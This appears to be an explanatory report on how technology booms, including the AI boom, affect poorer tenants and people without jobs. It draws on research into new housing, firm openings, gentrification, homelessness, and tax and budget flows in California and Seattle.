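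### Does new building help poorer tenants?

Most new homes are "market-rate", meaning the owner charges whatever tenants or buyers will pay, and few poor people can afford them. But a new flat can help a poorer household by starting a chain of moves. When an engineer moves into a new tower, a nurse can take the engineer's older flat, and someone else can take the nurse's former home. A technology job can help someone who is not qualified for it through a similar chain of job moves.

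The economist Evan Mast followed such chains by tracing the previous addresses of 52,000 people who had moved into new buildings in large American cities. He estimated that new market-rate housing for 100 people leads 45 to 70 people to leave neighbourhoods with below-median incomes, mostly within three years. That leaves more homes for others there. A chain ends early if the person who fills a vacancy comes from outside the city, or if a flat stays empty.

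New buildings can lower rents on the streets around them, even though expensive flats may also bring cafés and shops, attract richer tenants and encourage neighbouring landlords to charge more. Asquith, Mast and Reed found that large new buildings in low-income areas lowered nearby rents by about 6 per cent. They compared these rents with those slightly further away and those near sites that developers built on later. In New York, Li found that new towers attracted restaurants, but that rents within 500 feet still fell by 1 per cent for every 10 per cent increase in the number of homes. Louie and colleagues note that some, but not all, research on new building finds slower rent growth nearby.

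Average rents may fall even as rents for the poorest tenants rise. If cheap flats and luxury flats are almost separate markets, a new tower could lower rents for luxury flats while attracting people to the area who can outbid poorer tenants for cheap ones. One frequently cited study found that new market-rate housing raised rents for nearby low-income residents. Davis Vanguard's *Empirical Evidence Challenges Housing Supply Skepticism in Ongoing Affordability Debate* (2026) reports the housing writer Ned Resnikoff's argument that the researchers did not adjust for inflation and that the effect disappears when one does.

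How much this reply matters depends on how researchers compare rents. In a simple before-and-after comparison, ordinary inflation would look like an effect of the new building. But if researchers compare cheap flats near the building with similar flats further away in the same years, inflation raises both rents and largely cancels out. Asquith and colleagues and Li use this second method, which is a good reason to give their studies more weight.

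Resnikoff also criticises economists who predict small benefits from new building using models that assume values for price responses and for how fast older homes become cheaper. He points to cities that have built more or relaxed their rules, such as Austin, Auckland and Minneapolis. Rents in Austin have fallen, though he accepts that the exact causes are still debated.

A 6 per cent reduction in rent would save the SSI recipient in the $600 room $36 a month, more than the $21 that the boom added in the city with scarce housing. It would not help her if the developer had knocked down her building, and she still could not afford an ordinary flat. Thirty per cent of her income is $298 a month, which is often less than a landlord spends on taxes, insurance and repairs, so even a city that built very quickly would have to subsidise her rent.

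## What happens to people who live near a new technology employer?

Graduates who own homes near a new technology employer tend to gain the most, while nearby renters without degrees tend to lose. Those renters' average loss from a typical employer is small, equivalent to about 0.2 per cent of their wages. Gentrification, in which richer people move into a poorer neighbourhood, makes poor renters only slightly more likely to leave, because they move often wherever they live.

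### When a large employer opens nearby

*The Effects of High-skilled Firm Entry on Incumbent Residents* (Qian and Tan, 2021) examines 391 high-skilled firms that opened new sites in the United States between 1990 and 2010. Each firm promised at least 500 jobs, most of which required a degree. The sample includes Amazon and IBM, but also BMW, General Motors and Pfizer. The study used address histories, property details and financial records to follow existing residents over 13 years, including those who moved away. There were about 45 million of these residents, according to *The Role of High-Tech Firms in Driving Gentrification*, a summary from the Kenan Institute, a research centre at the University of North Carolina.

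Firms may choose neighbourhoods that would have become more expensive anyway. To allow for this, Qian and Tan used residents' characteristics, rents, home values and distance to other firms to predict where such firms were likely to open. They then compared people near the actual sites with people in similar neighbourhoods of the same county where a firm might have opened but did not.

They also had to combine changes in wages, rents and amenities, which are the shops, schools, safety and other features that make an area pleasant to live in. Nobody pays a separate price for a safer street, so economists infer its value from where people choose to live and work. Models of this kind give each pair of home and workplace a score:

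score = wage − (share of income spent locally × rent) − cost of commuting + amenities + personal taste

Wages and rents are expressed as logarithms, so changes in them can be read as percentages. If people keep moving to an area where rents have risen faster than wages, something else about the area has probably improved.

The table shows how the four groups of existing residents fared near a new employer.

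| Existing residents | Wages | Housing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates who own | Rose | Home gained value | Largest gain |
| Graduates who rent | Rose | Rent rose | Smaller gain |
| Owners without degrees | Roughly flat | Home gained value | Smaller gain than graduate owners |
| Renters without degrees | Roughly flat | Rent rose | Loss equal to 0.2% of earlier wages |

Five to eight years after the opening, graduate homeowners near the site had less debt, fewer missed payments and higher spending than those further away. Owners without degrees became more likely to leave the neighbourhood, and even the city. Some may have sold at a good price, so leaving was not necessarily a loss.

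A loss of 0.2 per cent is $60 a year for a renter who earned $30,000. The percentage cannot be calculated for retired and disabled renters, who had no wages, but they faced the same rents.

Losses were larger close to the site. Within a ten-minute commute, renters without degrees ended up $448 a year worse off relative to graduate homeowners, according to the Kenan Institute. This is the gap between the two groups, so if the homeowners gained $300, for example, the renters themselves lost $148.

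A firm that brought 1,000 employees to a metropolitan area of 1.1 million people produced a combined benefit for existing residents worth $25 million a year. That is about $23 per resident, or $25,000 per new job. Some groups could lose even when the total is this large. If 10,000 nearby renters lost $150 each, their combined loss would be only $1.5 million.

The paper's emphasis changed between versions. The April 2021 abstract gives the 0.2 per cent loss and describes low-skilled renters in general as harmed. In a later abstract, Tan and Qian (2021) instead report the $25 million benefit. They write that low-skilled residents gain less on average, and that low-skilled renters within ten minutes of the site lose the most. The evidence of harm is therefore clearest for people who live very close to the employer.

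These results may understate the effects in a technology hub. Qian and Tan studied places where only one such firm opened within five years, and Qian told the Kenan Institute that the effects in clusters could be much greater. In a doctoral thesis, *Essays in the economics of housing and labor markets* (Qian, 2021), he adds that low-skilled renters could lose a lot from the most extreme openings. If the loss grew in proportion to the number of jobs, an employer with 25,000 staff would leave these renters worse off by the equivalent of 5 per cent of their wages.

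### When a technology company sells shares to the public

A technology company can also change a neighbourhood without hiring anyone. When it lists on the stock market, its founders, staff and early investors can sell shares, and some of them spend the money on homes nearby.

Zhao (2025), in *The Silicon Divide*, studied 396 stock market listings by American technology companies between 2003 and 2017. He compared neighbourhoods within 15 miles of each headquarters with those 15 to 30 miles away. To account for where technology companies choose to locate, he also used the locations of 118 companies that planned to list but withdrew. This let him compare neighbourhoods that were equally far from a company that withdrew but at different distances from one that listed.

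Near the headquarters, a listing raised graduates' wages by 1.16 per cent and other workers' wages by 0.52 per cent. Rents rose by 0.8 per cent and house prices by 1.9 per cent. The number of employed people without degrees fell by 1.36 per cent. Unemployment did not measurably change, so Zhao concludes that these workers moved away.

Zhao also reports that workers without degrees lost real pay, but this depends on how living costs are measured. If housing makes up a third of their spending and only rents rise, their real pay grows by about 0.25 per cent. If local costs make up 68 per cent of their spending, a share that Zhao uses elsewhere, and all rise as fast as rents, their real pay is almost unchanged. Their real pay clearly falls only if living costs rise more like house prices than like rents. A retired renter would lose 0.3 to 0.5 per cent on the first two measures.

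Zhao's model of where people live and work gives a more negative result. In the model, well-being falls by 0.91 per cent for low-skilled workers and rises by 0.26 per cent for graduates. The fall for low-skilled workers is equivalent to a pay cut of just under 0.3 per cent, given Zhao's estimate of how strongly wages affect people's choices. This is close to Qian and Tan's figure for renters.

| | Qian and Tan | Zhao |
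|---|---|---|
| Event | 391 openings by high-skilled firms | 396 stock market listings |
| Years | 1990–2010 | 2003–2017 |
| Allowance for choice of site | Similar places where no firm opened | Distance to companies that withdrew a listing |
| Who the data describe | Individual residents, including those who moved | Neighbourhoods and commuters |
| Loss without a degree | 0.2% of wages, renters | About 0.3% of wages, all workers |

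Qian and Tan's design is better than Zhao's for studying existing residents. In Zhao's data, the number of low-skilled workers in a neighbourhood could fall because residents left, retired or earned degrees, or because fewer such workers moved in. The model treats any fall in their share as a sign that the area has become worse for them. It also assumes that everyone works and rents.

Zhao's results suggest that shareholders' wealth can raise housing costs even without many new jobs. Stock-market listings had larger effects on housing prices when the companies had venture capital, because their investors usually sell more shares. Companies that hired quickly had only slightly larger effects than others. His estimate that a listing makes nearby graduates 21.7 per cent more productive is harder to believe, since their wages rose by only about 1 per cent.

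Both studies compare people nearby with people further away, so they miss any citywide rent increase. This probably matters more for a large technology hub than for a single firm.

### Shops, schools and safety

New offices attract shops and restaurants. In *The Concentration of Economic Activity Within Cities*, Patto (2026) studied 43 large commercial buildings in São Paulo. Within 250 metres of a new building, employment in shops, restaurants, gyms and similar businesses grew 18.5 per cent more than it did between 500 metres and a kilometre away. Nearby areas gained about one such job for every three jobs in high-skilled offices. But some of the firms had moved from elsewhere in São Paulo, so the city as a whole gained fewer jobs than these neighbourhoods did.

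A new business helps its neighbours more if they can work there or afford what it sells. According to *Two Sided Sorting and Spatial Inequality in Cities* (2023), the effect of attracting firms to a poor area depends on whether they employ low-skilled people and whether they cater to rich or poor customers. For example, a discount grocer and a wine bar may employ the same number of people, but only the grocer can help a pensioner save money.

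Even small new employers can change a neighbourhood. In London, each technology startup added about 14 white-collar jobs to its neighbourhood and reduced the number of residents with blue-collar jobs by about three, according to research covered by UCLA Anderson Review. Restaurants in these neighbourhoods became more varied and more expensive.

Poor residents are more likely to benefit from better schools and lower crime. Gupta and Rodriguez, in *Firms for Funding*, compared American counties that won a large new plant with the runners-up. School districts in the winning counties spent more on teaching, and test scores improved slightly. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, richer people moved in after rent control ended in 1995. The economists David Autor, Christopher Palmer and Parag Pathak estimated that the change reduced crime in the city by about 16 per cent. Tenants who stay benefit from safer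 streets but have to pay higher rent.

### Who values the changes?

The same improvements can be worth more to richer residents. Diamond (2016), in *The Determinants and Welfare Implications of US Workers' Diverging Location Choices*, studied American cities between 1980 and 2000. Employers' demand for graduates drew them to particular cities, where amenities then improved and attracted more graduates. Diamond found that the gap in well-being between graduates and people with only a high-school education grew by more than the wage gap alone suggests, once changes in rents and amenities are included.

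Wages grew faster for both more- and less-educated workers in cities that were becoming more educated, but housing costs also rose much more, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The causes and consequences of US workers’ diverging locations by skill*.

Couture, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Income Growth and the Distributional Effects of Urban Spatial Sorting*, estimated what happens within cities when high earners' incomes rise. More high earners want to live near the restaurants and entertainment downtown, so developers replace cheaper neighbourhoods with more expensive ones, and land prices rise throughout the area. Poor tenants pay more for amenities they value less, or move to the suburbs.

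The researchers fitted a model to 27 large metropolitan areas and applied the change in incomes between 1990 and 2014, when the richest tenth gained about 20 per cent and the poorest tenth lost about 1 per cent. The table shows the effect of the resulting changes in neighbourhoods and housing costs, on top of the change in income.

| Income group | Owners and renters together | Renters only |
|---|---|---|
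| Poorest tenth | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| Richest tenth | +3.2% | +1.8% |

A renter in the poorest tenth, with an income of about $30,000 a year, lost roughly $210 a year. Poor renters who stayed downtown lost about $630 a year, or roughly a month's rent. About 30 per cent of the poorest downtown residents owned their homes, so the average loss for the whole group was smaller. Better parks and schools, paid for by a larger tax base, offset only part of the harm to renters.

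These estimates hold population constant. Adding the period's population growth made the average poor renter's loss about five times larger, or around $1,050 a year. A technology boom raises top incomes and also attracts newcomers, so the larger figure may be a better guide to a fast-growing hub. But the model covers rising top incomes from every source, not just technology.

In the same model, taxing expensive downtown housing to subsidise cheaper homes there kept more poor people downtown. The policy did not undo the rise in inequality, because much of the pressure on prices moved to the suburbs. Making it easier to build downtown reduced the harm to poor residents but did not stop richer people from moving in.

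French, Gandhi and Gilbert (2023), in *Quantifying the Welfare Effects of Gentrification on Incumbent Low-Income Renters*, found that poor renters value some of what comes with richer neighbours. They estimated that poor Black households would pay $1,224 more rent a year, and other poor households $312 more, to live where the share of graduates was 10 per cent higher (in 2010 dollars). If rents rose by $600 a year as the neighbourhood changed by that much, the average Black household would gain $624 and the average non-Black household would lose $288.

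The share of graduates is a proxy for everything that tends to come with them, including safer streets. But Almagro and Domínguez-Iino (2025), in *Location Sorting and Endogenous Amenities*, point out that gentrification may hurt poor residents by changing their neighbourhood as well as by raising housing costs. Residents who relied on a cheap café or a shop selling familiar food may have to travel further to find another.

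### Do poorer renters have to leave?

A neighbourhood can lose most of its poor residents even if few of them are forced out. French and colleagues followed more than a million low-income renting households in 50 large metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2019. Only about half stayed in the same neighbourhood for at least five years.

Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 poor renting households, and 500 of them would move away within five years even without gentrification. If richer households take all the vacated flats, the number of poor households halves, although rising rents have pushed nobody out. This hurts poor households elsewhere that would otherwise have moved in. If gentrification raises departures to 530, it has caused only 30 of them.

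Studies that follow individuals mostly find that gentrification has a small effect on whether residents leave. Brummet and Reed linked census records for the same people and found that gentrification modestly increased the number of original residents who left. These neighbourhoods changed mostly because of who moved in. Kacie Dragan, Ingrid Gould Ellen and Sherry Glied followed children in New York whose families received Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Children in gentrifying areas were no more likely to move than those in areas that stayed poor.

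The evidence on where people go is more mixed. Brummet and Reed found that those who left were not measurably worse off. In Qian and Tan's data, however, displaced renters tended to move to neighbourhoods with lower incomes and home values, where children had less chance of moving up the income scale. In Philadelphia, Lei Ding, Jackelyn Hwang and Eileen Divringi found that financially vulnerable residents of gentrifying areas were not much more likely to move than others, but those who did move were more likely to end up in a poorer neighbourhood.

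Moving also takes money and time, and separates people from friends and familiar services. French and colleagues estimate the fixed cost of a move within the same metropolitan area at $3,578 for a Black household and $1,692 for others. Having lived in the neighbourhood for at least five years added $612 for a Black household and $237 for others. The full cost also depends on how far away the new neighbourhood is and how much its share of graduates differs from that of the old one. If a move saved $100 a month in rent, a long-standing Black tenant would need about three and a half years to recover the fixed cost alone, and other long-standing tenants would need just over a year and a half.

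Many of those who stay also benefit. Brummet and Reed found that original residents who stayed lived among fewer poor people, and that homeowners gained from rising house prices. Some of the children became more likely to attend and finish college. The gains are largest for people who can keep their housing costs down, such as owners and tenants with subsidised or controlled rents. For other tenants, higher rents offset at least some of the gains.

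French and colleagues found that poor renters whose neighbourhoods gentrified fared, on average, about as well as those whose neighbourhoods stayed poor. But they compared renters within the same metropolitan area, so their comparison may not detect the harm if a technology boom raises rents across the whole San Francisco area and hurts both groups. They conclude that the metropolitan area where poor renters lived mattered more than the neighbourhood. Keeping a whole area affordable may therefore help poor renters more than protecting their right to stay at one address.

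Their model also links a household's income to the jobs it can reach, so it doesn't fit retired and disabled renters well. Long-term tenants have more to lose from a rent increase, and research on rent control suggests that many of them are older. In 1994, San Francisco extended rent control to small apartment buildings that had been exempt. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2020) estimate in *Rent Control Effects* that this was worth $6,600 a year to older households and $2,300 to younger ones.

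According to Qian's thesis, the law made covered tenants about 20 per cent less likely to move and helped them stay in the city. But affected landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15 per cent, by selling to owner-occupiers or redeveloping. Rents across the city rose by 5.1 per cent, which hurt later tenants. The researchers suggest that the government could instead insure tenants against large rent increases, so that the cost would not fall on landlords.

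### Rents and homelessness

Even when the average loss is small, the harm to a few people can be severe. A tenant with no savings who falls $50 short each month may eventually lose their home.

Homelessness is more common where rents are high. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office found that a $100 increase in median monthly rent was associated with a 9 per cent increase in homelessness. At that rate, a 3.6 per cent rise in a median rent of $1,500 would increase homelessness by about 5 per cent, or 100 people in a city with 2,000 homeless residents. *Homelessness Is a Housing Problem* (2022), by Gregg Colburn and Clayton Page Aldern, compares American regions and finds that rents and vacancy rates explain differences in homelessness better than rates of poverty, addiction or mental illness do. Poverty, addiction and mental illness still help to determine who becomes homeless when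 housing is scarce.

Areas with high rents differ in other ways, so these comparisons cannot prove that rents cause homelessness. The federal housing department's Family Options Study, a randomised trial, provides stronger evidence that affordability matters. It enrolled more than 2,000 families who were staying in homeless shelters and offered some of them long-term help with rent. About 20 months later, the families offered this help were less than half as likely to have recently been homeless or living in someone else's home as families left to find the usual help.

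Zhao estimated the effect directly and found that a technology company's listing increased the number of homeless people nearby by about 0.6 per cent, which would be 12 people in the city with 2,000 homeless people. This estimate is plausible. Rents rose by 0.8 per cent, or about $8 a month on a $1,000 flat, and the Government Accountability Office's figure implies that a rent increase of that size would raise homelessness by about 0.7 per cent.

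But the homelessness data are too coarse to show much about particular neighbourhoods. Official counts cover large areas, and Zhao divided each count among neighbourhoods according to their population. This method gives every neighbourhood in a counting area the same homelessness rate, and makes those whose populations grow faster appear to gain more homeless people. The counts also do not record where people lived before they became homeless, so Zhao could not check whether they were former tenants from the same area.

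## How much reaches people without jobs through taxes?

Taxes can help residents whom no employer will hire, but most of the tax on a technology salary goes to the state and federal governments, not the city. Governments collect about $127,000 on a $300,000 salary in San Francisco, and the city gets a few hundred dollars of that directly. Seattle gets more because it taxes large employers' payrolls. California gets a large share, but under its spending rules, much of any windfall goes to schools and reserves. Revenue from the AI boom has done more to postpone cuts in poor people's health care than to expand that care.

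### The tax on one salary

The table gives approximate tax amounts for a single renter without children who earns $300,000 in 2026, pays nothing into a pension plan and spends $40,000 on goods that carry sales tax. It assumes that the Seattle employer is one of the city's largest.

| Tax | San Francisco | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax | $64,100 | $68,100 |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes, worker and employer | $32,500 | $32,500 |
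| State income tax | $23,700 | 0 |
| Worker's state insurance contributions | $3,900 | $3,200 |
| Sales tax, state's part | $2,400 | $2,600 |
| Sales tax, city's part | $400 | $400 |
| City payroll tax on the employer | 0 | $4,500 |
| **Federal total** | **$96,600** | **$100,600** |
| **State total** | **$30,000** | **$5,800** |
| **City total** | **$400** | **$4,900** |

Federal income tax is lower in San Francisco because the worker can deduct California's taxes from taxable income. The city receives 0.3 per cent of the total in San Francisco and 4.4 per cent in Seattle. Both cities also tax firms' sales, and tenants pay part of the property tax through their rent, but neither amount can be calculated from a salary alone. A city collects less if it has given the employer a tax break.

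Some of the federal and state tax returns to San Francisco's residents, who make up about 0.24 per cent of the country's population and 2.1 per cent of California's. If both governments spent this money evenly per person, the city's residents would receive about $230 of the federal tax and $630 of the state tax. Adding the city's own $400 gives about $1,260, or 1 per cent of the total tax.

Much of the federal money goes to people without jobs, through Social Security, Medicare and SSI, but these benefits don't rise when pay in a city rises.

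### Why expensive cities pay more federal tax

Federal tax brackets don't adjust for local prices. Suppose a technician could earn $100,000 in a cheap city or $150,000 in one where everything costs 50 per cent more. Before tax, the two salaries buy the same amount. A single worker would pay about $20,800 in federal income and payroll taxes on the first salary and $36,200 on the second. After tax, the worker in the expensive city can buy about 4 per cent less.

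In *The Unequal Geographic Burden of Federal Taxation*, Albouy (2009) estimated that workers in high-wage cities pay 27 per cent more federal tax than otherwise identical workers in low-wage cities. The extra tax discourages people from moving to high-wage cities. In Albouy's simulations, it lowers long-run employment there by 13 per cent, land prices by 21 per cent and housing prices by 5 per cent.

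A retired renter in one of these cities gains from the lower housing costs. If rents fell as much as housing prices, a tenant paying $1,200 a month would save $60. A job-seeker in the same city would save as much but have fewer job openings to apply for. These effects come from simulations based on older tax rules, so their sizes may have changed, but tax brackets still don't adjust for local prices.

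According to CBS News, Albouy also argues that a disproportionate share of federal spending goes to rural and suburban areas. Part of the gain from a technology boom therefore reaches people in places without technology firms. Some of those places have low employment rates, so the money may help more people without jobs there than it would in San Francisco.

### Tax on stock pay

Technology firms often pay staff partly in shares. A common form is the restricted stock unit, which becomes a share on a set date. Federal and state governments tax the share's value on that date as ordinary income. If the engineer also received $200,000 in shares, California would collect about $20,000 more in income tax, and San Francisco would get nothing directly. In Seattle, the city would collect about $3,000 more from the employer.

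The Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives California's legislature independent advice on the budget, estimated in December 2025 that stock pay at technology companies accounted for about 10 per cent of the income tax that employers withhold. That is roughly $10 billion a year, or about $250 for each Californian. Only part of that comes from the latest boom.

Employment in California was flat and total pay grew by about 2 per cent a year, yet the state income tax withheld from pay other than these shares grew by about 8 per cent. The office could not fully explain this but suspects an indirect link to the stock market. In a boom like this, a resident without a job has little chance of gaining through new vacancies, so any benefit that comes through taxes matters more.

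Share sales bring in more tax revenue. According to California's *May Revision*, the governor's updated budget plan for 2026–27, a spike in capital gains during 2025 had brought in $11.9 billion more than expected by April 2026. Shareholders who don't sell pay no tax on their gains.

That is one reason stock market listings by AI companies may produce less revenue than California hoped, according to *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rich shareholders can borrow against their shares and leave them to heirs, who owe no income tax on the gain made before they inherited. Some firms have also let staff sell shares before the listing, or have issued stock that workers receive without waiting for one. The state then collects some of the tax earlier, so less is left to collect when the company lists.

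### How California divides a windfall

California's constitution determines where much of the extra revenue goes. Proposition 98, which voters passed in 1988, sets a minimum budget for schools and community colleges that normally takes about 40 cents of each extra dollar. Proposition 2, from 2014, requires the state to save money and pay down debt.

The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025) shows how little of a revenue increase can remain after required spending. In November 2025 the office raised its revenue estimate for a three-year period by $11.1 billion. Of this, $7.0 billion had to go to schools and colleges, partly to make up for earlier underfunding, and $3.4 billion to reserves and debt. That left $0.7 billion for everything else, including health care and cash aid. The cost of existing programmes rose by $5.7 billion over the same period, so the expected deficit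 grew from $12.6 billion to $17.7 billion despite the boom.

School funding helps people without jobs if they have children. The 2026–27 budget added $2.4 billion for special education, which may give some relief to a parent who cares full-time for a disabled child. A retired renter with no children at school gains nothing from this funding.

Other help depends on state and local revenue to different degrees, as the table shows for California.

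| Help | Who pays | Can extra state or local revenue increase it? |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security and Medicare | Federal government | No |
| SSI | Federal government, with a state supplement | Only the supplement |
| Medi-Cal, health insurance for people on low incomes | Federal and state governments | Yes |
| Home care for disabled and older people | Federal, state and county governments | Yes |
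| General Assistance, cash for adults with very little income | Counties | Yes |
| Unemployment benefit | Employers, through a separate tax | Only if the state changes the law |

### Did spending on people without jobs rise?

State spending rose above what it would otherwise have been, but much of the extra money kept existing services going. *The 2026-27 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) reports $5.7 billion of new spending that the legislature was free to allocate. About 87 per cent of it was for one year only. Health programmes received almost 40 per cent of the $5.7 billion, including almost $1.3 billion to delay planned cuts in payments to clinics and dentists who treat Medi-Cal patients.

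The budget also included $400 million for homelessness programmes, $200 million for affordable rental housing and $228 million for new childcare places, though it cut $127 million from childcare places elsewhere. Another $668 million paid interest on money California had borrowed from the federal government for unemployment benefits, but did not increase those benefits. The legislature also rejected the governor's proposed cuts to home care for disabled and older people, according to the Assembly Budget Committee.

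Delaying a service cut helps someone who keeps a dentist or a carer for another year. But it can't offset a higher rent, because the person is only keeping a service they already had.

Some of the cuts will still happen. From July 2027, California will lower the amount of savings and other assets that older and disabled people can have and still qualify for Medi-Cal. At the same time, it will limit coverage for about 150,000 immigrants, including refugees, to emergency and pregnancy care, according to the Los Angeles news site LAist.

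The windfall also came just as a 2025 federal law, H.R. 1, cut federal health and food aid. The law requires many adults to work or do similar activities to keep their health coverage. State officials expect 1.3 million people to lose Medi-Cal and 700,000 to lose food benefits by 2029–30. California has replaced some of the lost federal funding for emergency care and administration, but it has not replaced the lost benefits.

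### When share prices fall

California typically gets between 40 and 50 per cent of its income tax from the top 1 per cent of filers, according to *Stock Market Volatility Is a Growing Threat to California's Upcoming Budget* (Winegarden, 2026), published by a free-market think tank. Their incomes rise and fall with share prices much more than a nurse's wage does.

The Legislative Analyst's Office says that sharp reversals followed similar revenue surges in 2000, 2006 and 2021. After the 2021 surge, the state had to close deficits of $27 billion, $55 billion and $15 billion in successive years. It drew on its reserves to do so, and the Safety Net Reserve, which held $900 million in 2023–24, is now empty.

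The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (November 2026) states that the AI boom appears to be a speculative bubble. Its main forecast allows for some risk of a market fall and shows a $2 billion deficit at the end of 2027–28. If the market crashed during 2027, annual deficits would exceed $30 billion, and the state's $19.6 billion in general reserves would cover less than eight months of a deficit that size.

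Even without a crash, the deficit could reach $15 billion in 2028–29. Gabe Petek, the head of the office, said that closing such a gap with cuts would mean reversing essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20 (Yu, 2026, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*). One of these expansions gave Medi-Cal to undocumented adults. After a crash, the cuts would probably come just as more people lost their jobs and needed help.

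The budget writer Jason Sisney is more optimistic. In *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April* (2026), he calculates that if collections continue to beat the budget's forecast by $1.1 billion a month, the state will have about $30 billion more than planned by the middle of 2028. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects $11 billion more than planned. Sisney accepts that the result could be well outside this range, and in the week before he wrote, the S&P 500 share index had fallen by almost 9 per cent before recovering about half the loss. Such revenue is most safely used for things that don't create a permanent cost, such as reserves or building homes, because a disabled person who needs home care every week can't rely on money that may disappear in two years.

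### Why rising home prices bring in so little property tax

California's Proposition 13, which voters passed in 1978, limits what cities gain when home values rise. It caps the basic property tax at 1 per cent of a property's assessed value. That value starts at the purchase price and can rise by no more than 2 per cent a year until the property changes hands.

Suppose someone bought a house for $300,000 in 1996 that is now worth $1.5 million. Its assessed value in 2026 would be at most about $543,000, so the basic tax would be about $5,400. A newcomer who bought an identical house next door would pay $15,000.

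Suppose a city has 100,000 homes worth $1.5 million each, and a technology boom raises their prices by 10 per cent. If the tax followed market prices, it would bring in another $150 million a year. Under Proposition 13, the boom adds revenue only from homes that sell. If 3 per cent of them sell in the first year, that is $4.5 million. The amount grows slowly as more homes sell, and the city has to share it with schools and other local bodies.

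Proposition 13 limits increases in property tax, which protects retired homeowners but leaves less money for the services that retired renters use. An owner on a fixed pension can stay in a house that has quintupled in price without a matching rise in property tax. Companies benefit too, since the same limits apply to offices and shops.

New buildings are an exception because assessors value them at current prices. A new flat worth $800,000 immediately adds about $8,000 a year in tax, so allowing more construction can both ease rents and raise revenue.

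Higher property prices bring Seattle little extra tax revenue, because under Washington law a city's total tax on existing property can usually grow by only 1 per cent a year unless voters approve more.

### Seattle's payroll tax

Seattle taxes technology pay more directly. Its council passed the JumpStart tax on large employers in 2020, and it took effect in 2021. In 2026 the tax applies to firms whose payroll exceeded about $9.1 million in 2025, and covers workers who earn at least $194,452, according to Patriot Software's *Seattle’s JumpStart Tax*. Rates run from 0.746 to 2.557 per cent, depending on the firm's payroll and the worker's pay.

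Once a worker's pay passes the threshold, the employer owes tax on all of it. A business group's estimate in KOMO 4's *Seattle business group says JumpStart tax is pushing jobs investment toward Bellevue* (2026) therefore starts at $1,450 a job, which is 0.746 per cent of $194,452.

The tax can also change by a larger percentage than share prices do. Suppose one of the largest employers pays an engineer $300,000 in salary and $200,000 in shares, and owes Seattle about $7,500. If the shares double in value, the engineer's total pay rises by 40 per cent to $700,000. The highest rate, which starts at $518,538, then applies to all of that pay, and the tax more than doubles to about $17,900.

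Employers owed about $295 million for the first year, 2021, according to the Washington Research Council. Figures reported by Capitol Hill Seattle (2025), a local news site, imply that the total fell to about $253 million in 2022, when technology shares slumped, then rose to $311 million in 2023 and $360 million in 2024. The 2024 total is roughly $450 per resident, far more than San Francisco could expect from sales tax on technology workers' shopping.

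The revenue has been hard to forecast. It was $42 million above the forecast in 2023 and $47 million below it in 2024. The 2024 shortfall was larger than the $43 million reserve the mayor had proposed to protect against such swings, according to a statement from the Seattle Mayor's Office (2025).

A few companies could also change how much the tax raises by moving staff. Ten employers pay three-quarters of it, and nine of them are in technology-related industries, according to research on the city's economy reported by GeekWire. The researchers estimate that Seattle would lose about $50 million a year if a large company moved 10,000 workers elsewhere.

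### What happened to the housing money

The council designed the JumpStart tax partly to pay for affordable housing and environmental projects, and created a separate fund for the money in 2021. It then approved transfers from the tax to the city's general budget for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Everett Post reports that the city has increasingly used the revenue to cover deficits. According to Ground News' digest of press coverage, *Five Years in, New Analysis Ties Seattle’s ‘JumpStart’ Tax to Downtown Decline*, about $201 million, or 47 per cent of the revenue, goes to general operations. The digest attributes the figure to city budget documents.

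The $201 million transferred to the general budget would help build about 1,300 homes, assuming a city subsidy of $150,000 a home. The general budget also pays for services that people without jobs use, so the number of homes alone doesn't measure their loss. Mayor Katie Wilson, who helped design the tax before taking office, told KOMO 4 that the revenue had saved the city from deep cuts. The transfers probably hurt people waiting for an affordable flat and helped those who would have lost a service. Since 2025 the city has also had a separate tax for publicly owned housing, which takes 5 per cent of any pay above $1 million.

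The Downtown Seattle Association, a business group, argues that JumpStart is driving employers away. It compares Seattle with neighbouring Bellevue, which has no such tax, and says that downtown Seattle has lost about 30,000 jobs since 2020 and that its office values have fallen 48 per cent. In Bellevue, commercial property values rose 7 per cent.

This is weak evidence that the tax caused the decline. JumpStart began during the pandemic, when many office workers started working from home. The association's own *JumpStart Promised Growth. Seattle Got an Economic Slowdown* (2026) also lists other differences between the cities, including Seattle's higher minimum wage and property taxes. For the engineer on $300,000, the tax is 1.5 per cent of pay. But a firm can move to Bellevue without losing its staff, so even a small tax might influence where it opens its next office. A job-seeker in Seattle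 could still apply for work there, but Seattle would lose tax revenue that pays for its shelters and housing.

### What growth costs a city

New residents use streets, parks and emergency services, and some have children who need school places. Whether they bring in more than they cost depends partly on where they live. Suppose city services for one more resident cost $2,500 a year, and an engineer who moves to San Francisco brings the city $400 a year in sales tax. If the engineer moves into a new $800,000 flat and the city keeps half of the $8,000 in annual property tax, the city gains $1,900 a year. If the engineer takes a spare room in an old building, the property tax doesn't change and the city loses $2,100 a year. Neither figure includes any tax on the employer.

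A boom also makes the city's existing services more expensive. Governments compete with private firms for accountants and electricians, and their bus drivers and teachers have to pay local rents. If staff account for 60 per cent of a city's spending and their pay rises by 5 per cent along with other local wages, the city needs 3 per cent more revenue to provide the same services, or $150 million a year on a $5 billion budget.

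If the city doesn't raise pay, it may struggle to fill vacancies, which would affect people without jobs because they depend heavily on public staff. A disabled man whose carer moves to a cheaper county may have the same approved hours of care but nobody to work them. Doctors have a similar problem with Medi-Cal, which pays them a standard statewide fee that does not rise with San Francisco rents.

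### Voting on technology wealth

In November 2026, voters in California and Washington decided several measures on how to tax high incomes and fortunes and how to use the money.

| Measure | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 2 | Doubles the limit on the state's main reserve to 20 per cent of general tax revenue | Approved |
| California Proposition 3 | Makes higher income tax rates on top earners permanent | Approved |
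| California Proposition 40 | One-time tax of 5 per cent on billionaires' wealth | Rejected |
| California Proposition 42 | Bans future state taxes on financial assets | Approved |
| Washington referendum | Keeps a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million | Tax upheld |

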